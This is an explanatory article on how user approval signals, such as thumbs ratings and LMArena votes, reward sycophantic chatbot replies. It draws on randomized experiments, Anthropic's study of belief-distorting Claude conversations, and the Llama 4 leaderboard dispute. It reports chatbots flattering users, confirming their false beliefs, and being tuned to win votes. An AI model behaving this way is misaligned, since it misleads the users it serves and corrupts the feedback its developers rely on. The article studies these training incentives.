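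The difference in quality ratings is large enough to matter for training, though it looks small. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings in the live chat typically varied by about 1.4 points around the average. With that much variation, someone who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than someone from the other group about 59% of the time, with ties split evenly. By coincidence, Chatbot Arena voters in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data also chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time.

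These experiments come closer than the GPT-4o case to isolating a cause, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. A warm, human-sounding tone made almost no difference, so people probably liked the approval itself. Telling participants that a person had written the reply raised its ratings but did not change how much it influenced them. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so the higher ratings for approving replies could come from enjoying approval or from resenting criticism. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version with only two of the experiments, reported the same pattern.

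### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a second company in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and academic co-authors. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt someone else's moral judgements, or act in ways that don't fit their own values. Examples include a chatbot confirming that a user's family is spying on them, or writing every message in a romance for the user to send unaltered. Such conversations are rare. The most common severe kind, distortion of the user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. In these conversations, the chatbot usually sycophantically validated something the user already believed.

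The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Claude Opus 4.5, as the judge, flagged those with a moderate or severe risk. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the flagged conversations than of conversations overall. The pattern was similar within every subject area, so differences between subjects, such as users clicking thumbs-down when their code doesn't run, don't fully explain it.

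Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was well below average when users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false and had not discovered the mistake.

Here a model judge flagged harm in conversations that users liked, which supports the idea that one could have flagged the GPT-4o update. Its accuracy is harder to determine. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That is a lenient standard, because a judge that always answered "mild" would fail it only when the human answered "severe".

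The same study tested a reward model, a preference model used to train AI assistants. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited harmful deference, and kept the 360 most likely to draw harmful replies. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the reward model pick the best from increasingly large subsets of them. The share of harmful replies among its picks changed little as the subsets grew. So this reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the strong preference for harmful replies that the thumbs data suggest.

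That is the closest thing to a comparison between user feedback and model grading in a company's own data, but it is loose because the thumbs ratings came from real conversations and the preference model's scores came from invented prompts. The judge that labeled replies as harmful was also inconsistent, and the researchers warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. A preference model that favors neither harmful nor harmless replies also leaves harmful replies about as common as they were before.

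### Votes on LMArena

Public votes are easier to study because Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, publishes many of them. Visitors vote on replies without knowing which models wrote them, and the site ranks the models from these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. Companies advertise their positions in the ranking, so they have a reason to train for the voters' taste.

In August 2024 the operator tried to separate what a model says from how it says it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the formula:

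log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words count for more in a short reply than in a long one. The fitted γ was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for headings, bold type and lists. If one unit is a standard deviation, as the rescaling suggests, a reply longer by that amount beats an equally strong rival 56% of the time.

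Correcting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS warned that the data can't show that length itself wins votes. A reply that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, so the correction may remove some credit for quality.

A second correction, for tone, came in April 2025 with LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which used a Gemini model to sort replies into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Much of that advantage may come from other features of the replies, because in the full analysis the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, and LMArena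 suggests that in these cases users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

A reply can be cheerful without flattering the user, and neither correction measures whether a reply agrees with the user. The votes also reflect more than style. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper, finds that the quality voters perceive in a model is strongly associated with its results on standard tests, and that voters differ mainly in their taste for features such as length, tone and formatting.

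### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and an experimental version of its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The publicly downloadable version was different, and it later ranked below several older models. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reports that the experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

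LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced new rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta had labelled the model experimental and optimised for conversation. Despite its headline, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the existing rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

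The incident shows that a company could tune a model to win votes and that the tuned model did much better with voters than the public version. It doesn't show which features won the votes. The experimental version dropped in the ranking when LMArena corrected for style and tone, so style and tone probably account for part of its success. The emojis that attracted so much comment probably didn't contribute to it.

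In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release, and argued that a company can inflate its score by publishing only the best of many. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. Arena replied that the gain is small, about 11 rating points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of contests instead of 50%.

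The operator's answer covers variants that scored well by chance, since fresh votes will correct their scores. But if a variant scored well because its replies were longer and more cheerful, fresh votes from the same kind of visitor will confirm its score, because averaging doesn't remove a preference that voters share. Choosing among 27 variants is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, and it selects for whatever the voters like.

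Singh and colleagues also trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data and saw its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that a model judge scores that test, so the result is no evidence about human votes. The result is still relevant to whether judges share voters' preferences, because data from a site built on human votes raised the model's win rate with a model judge. The judge may prefer the same style as voters, or the training may have made the model better at that sort of prompt, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

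### Users' clicks and paid raters' labels

Together, these cases leave little doubt that users' approval rewards some undesirable behavior in widely used products. They are much weaker evidence about which human weakness is responsible, because a thumbs-up looks the same whatever the reason for it. Someone who gave one to the April version of GPT-4o may have enjoyed the praise, believed a false claim, been too upset to want an argument, or just liked the new tone.

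Nor can one assume that paid raters would have clicked the same way. They rate the answers a company assigns to them, usually with guidelines, whereas users rate what they like when they like. This choice can reverse a result. Suppose 10,000 users receive a flattering reply and 10,000 a candid one:

| Reply | Pleased users | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs that are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
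| Flattering | 6,000 | 300 (5% of the pleased) | 80 (2% of the rest) | 79% |
| Candid | 7,000 | 140 (2% of the pleased) | 60 (2% of the rest) | 70% |

More users were pleased with the candid reply than with the flattering one, but users pleased by flattery were more likely to click, so the flattering reply got more thumbs-up ratings. Paid raters with the same tastes as the users would have preferred the candid reply, because they had to judge every reply.

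The mix of people who click can also change over time. Risky conversations became more common in Anthropic's thumbs data during 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest this may be because better models make fewer plain errors, so fewer people click to complain about them and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. The company can also learn from a thumb that a reply pleased someone, but not whether a franker reply would have pleased them more, as it could by paying a rater to rank the two.

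Users also have a personal stake in the answer, and the chatbot may remember things about them, so training could teach it what pleases each kind of person. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised quality ratings at least as much for imagined quarrels as for people's own. The experiments differed in other ways, but this is a reason to doubt that lacking a personal stake makes paid raters immune to flattery, especially when their job is to play the part of a user.

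Users have an advantage over paid raters because they may find out how the advice turned out. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If a company measures that by how often people come back, it may reward sycophancy again, because participants in the live chat rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher after a sycophantic conversation. Asking users weeks later whether the advice had worked would be better. It would probably reveal the messages they wished they hadn't sent, but it would not reveal false beliefs they still held.
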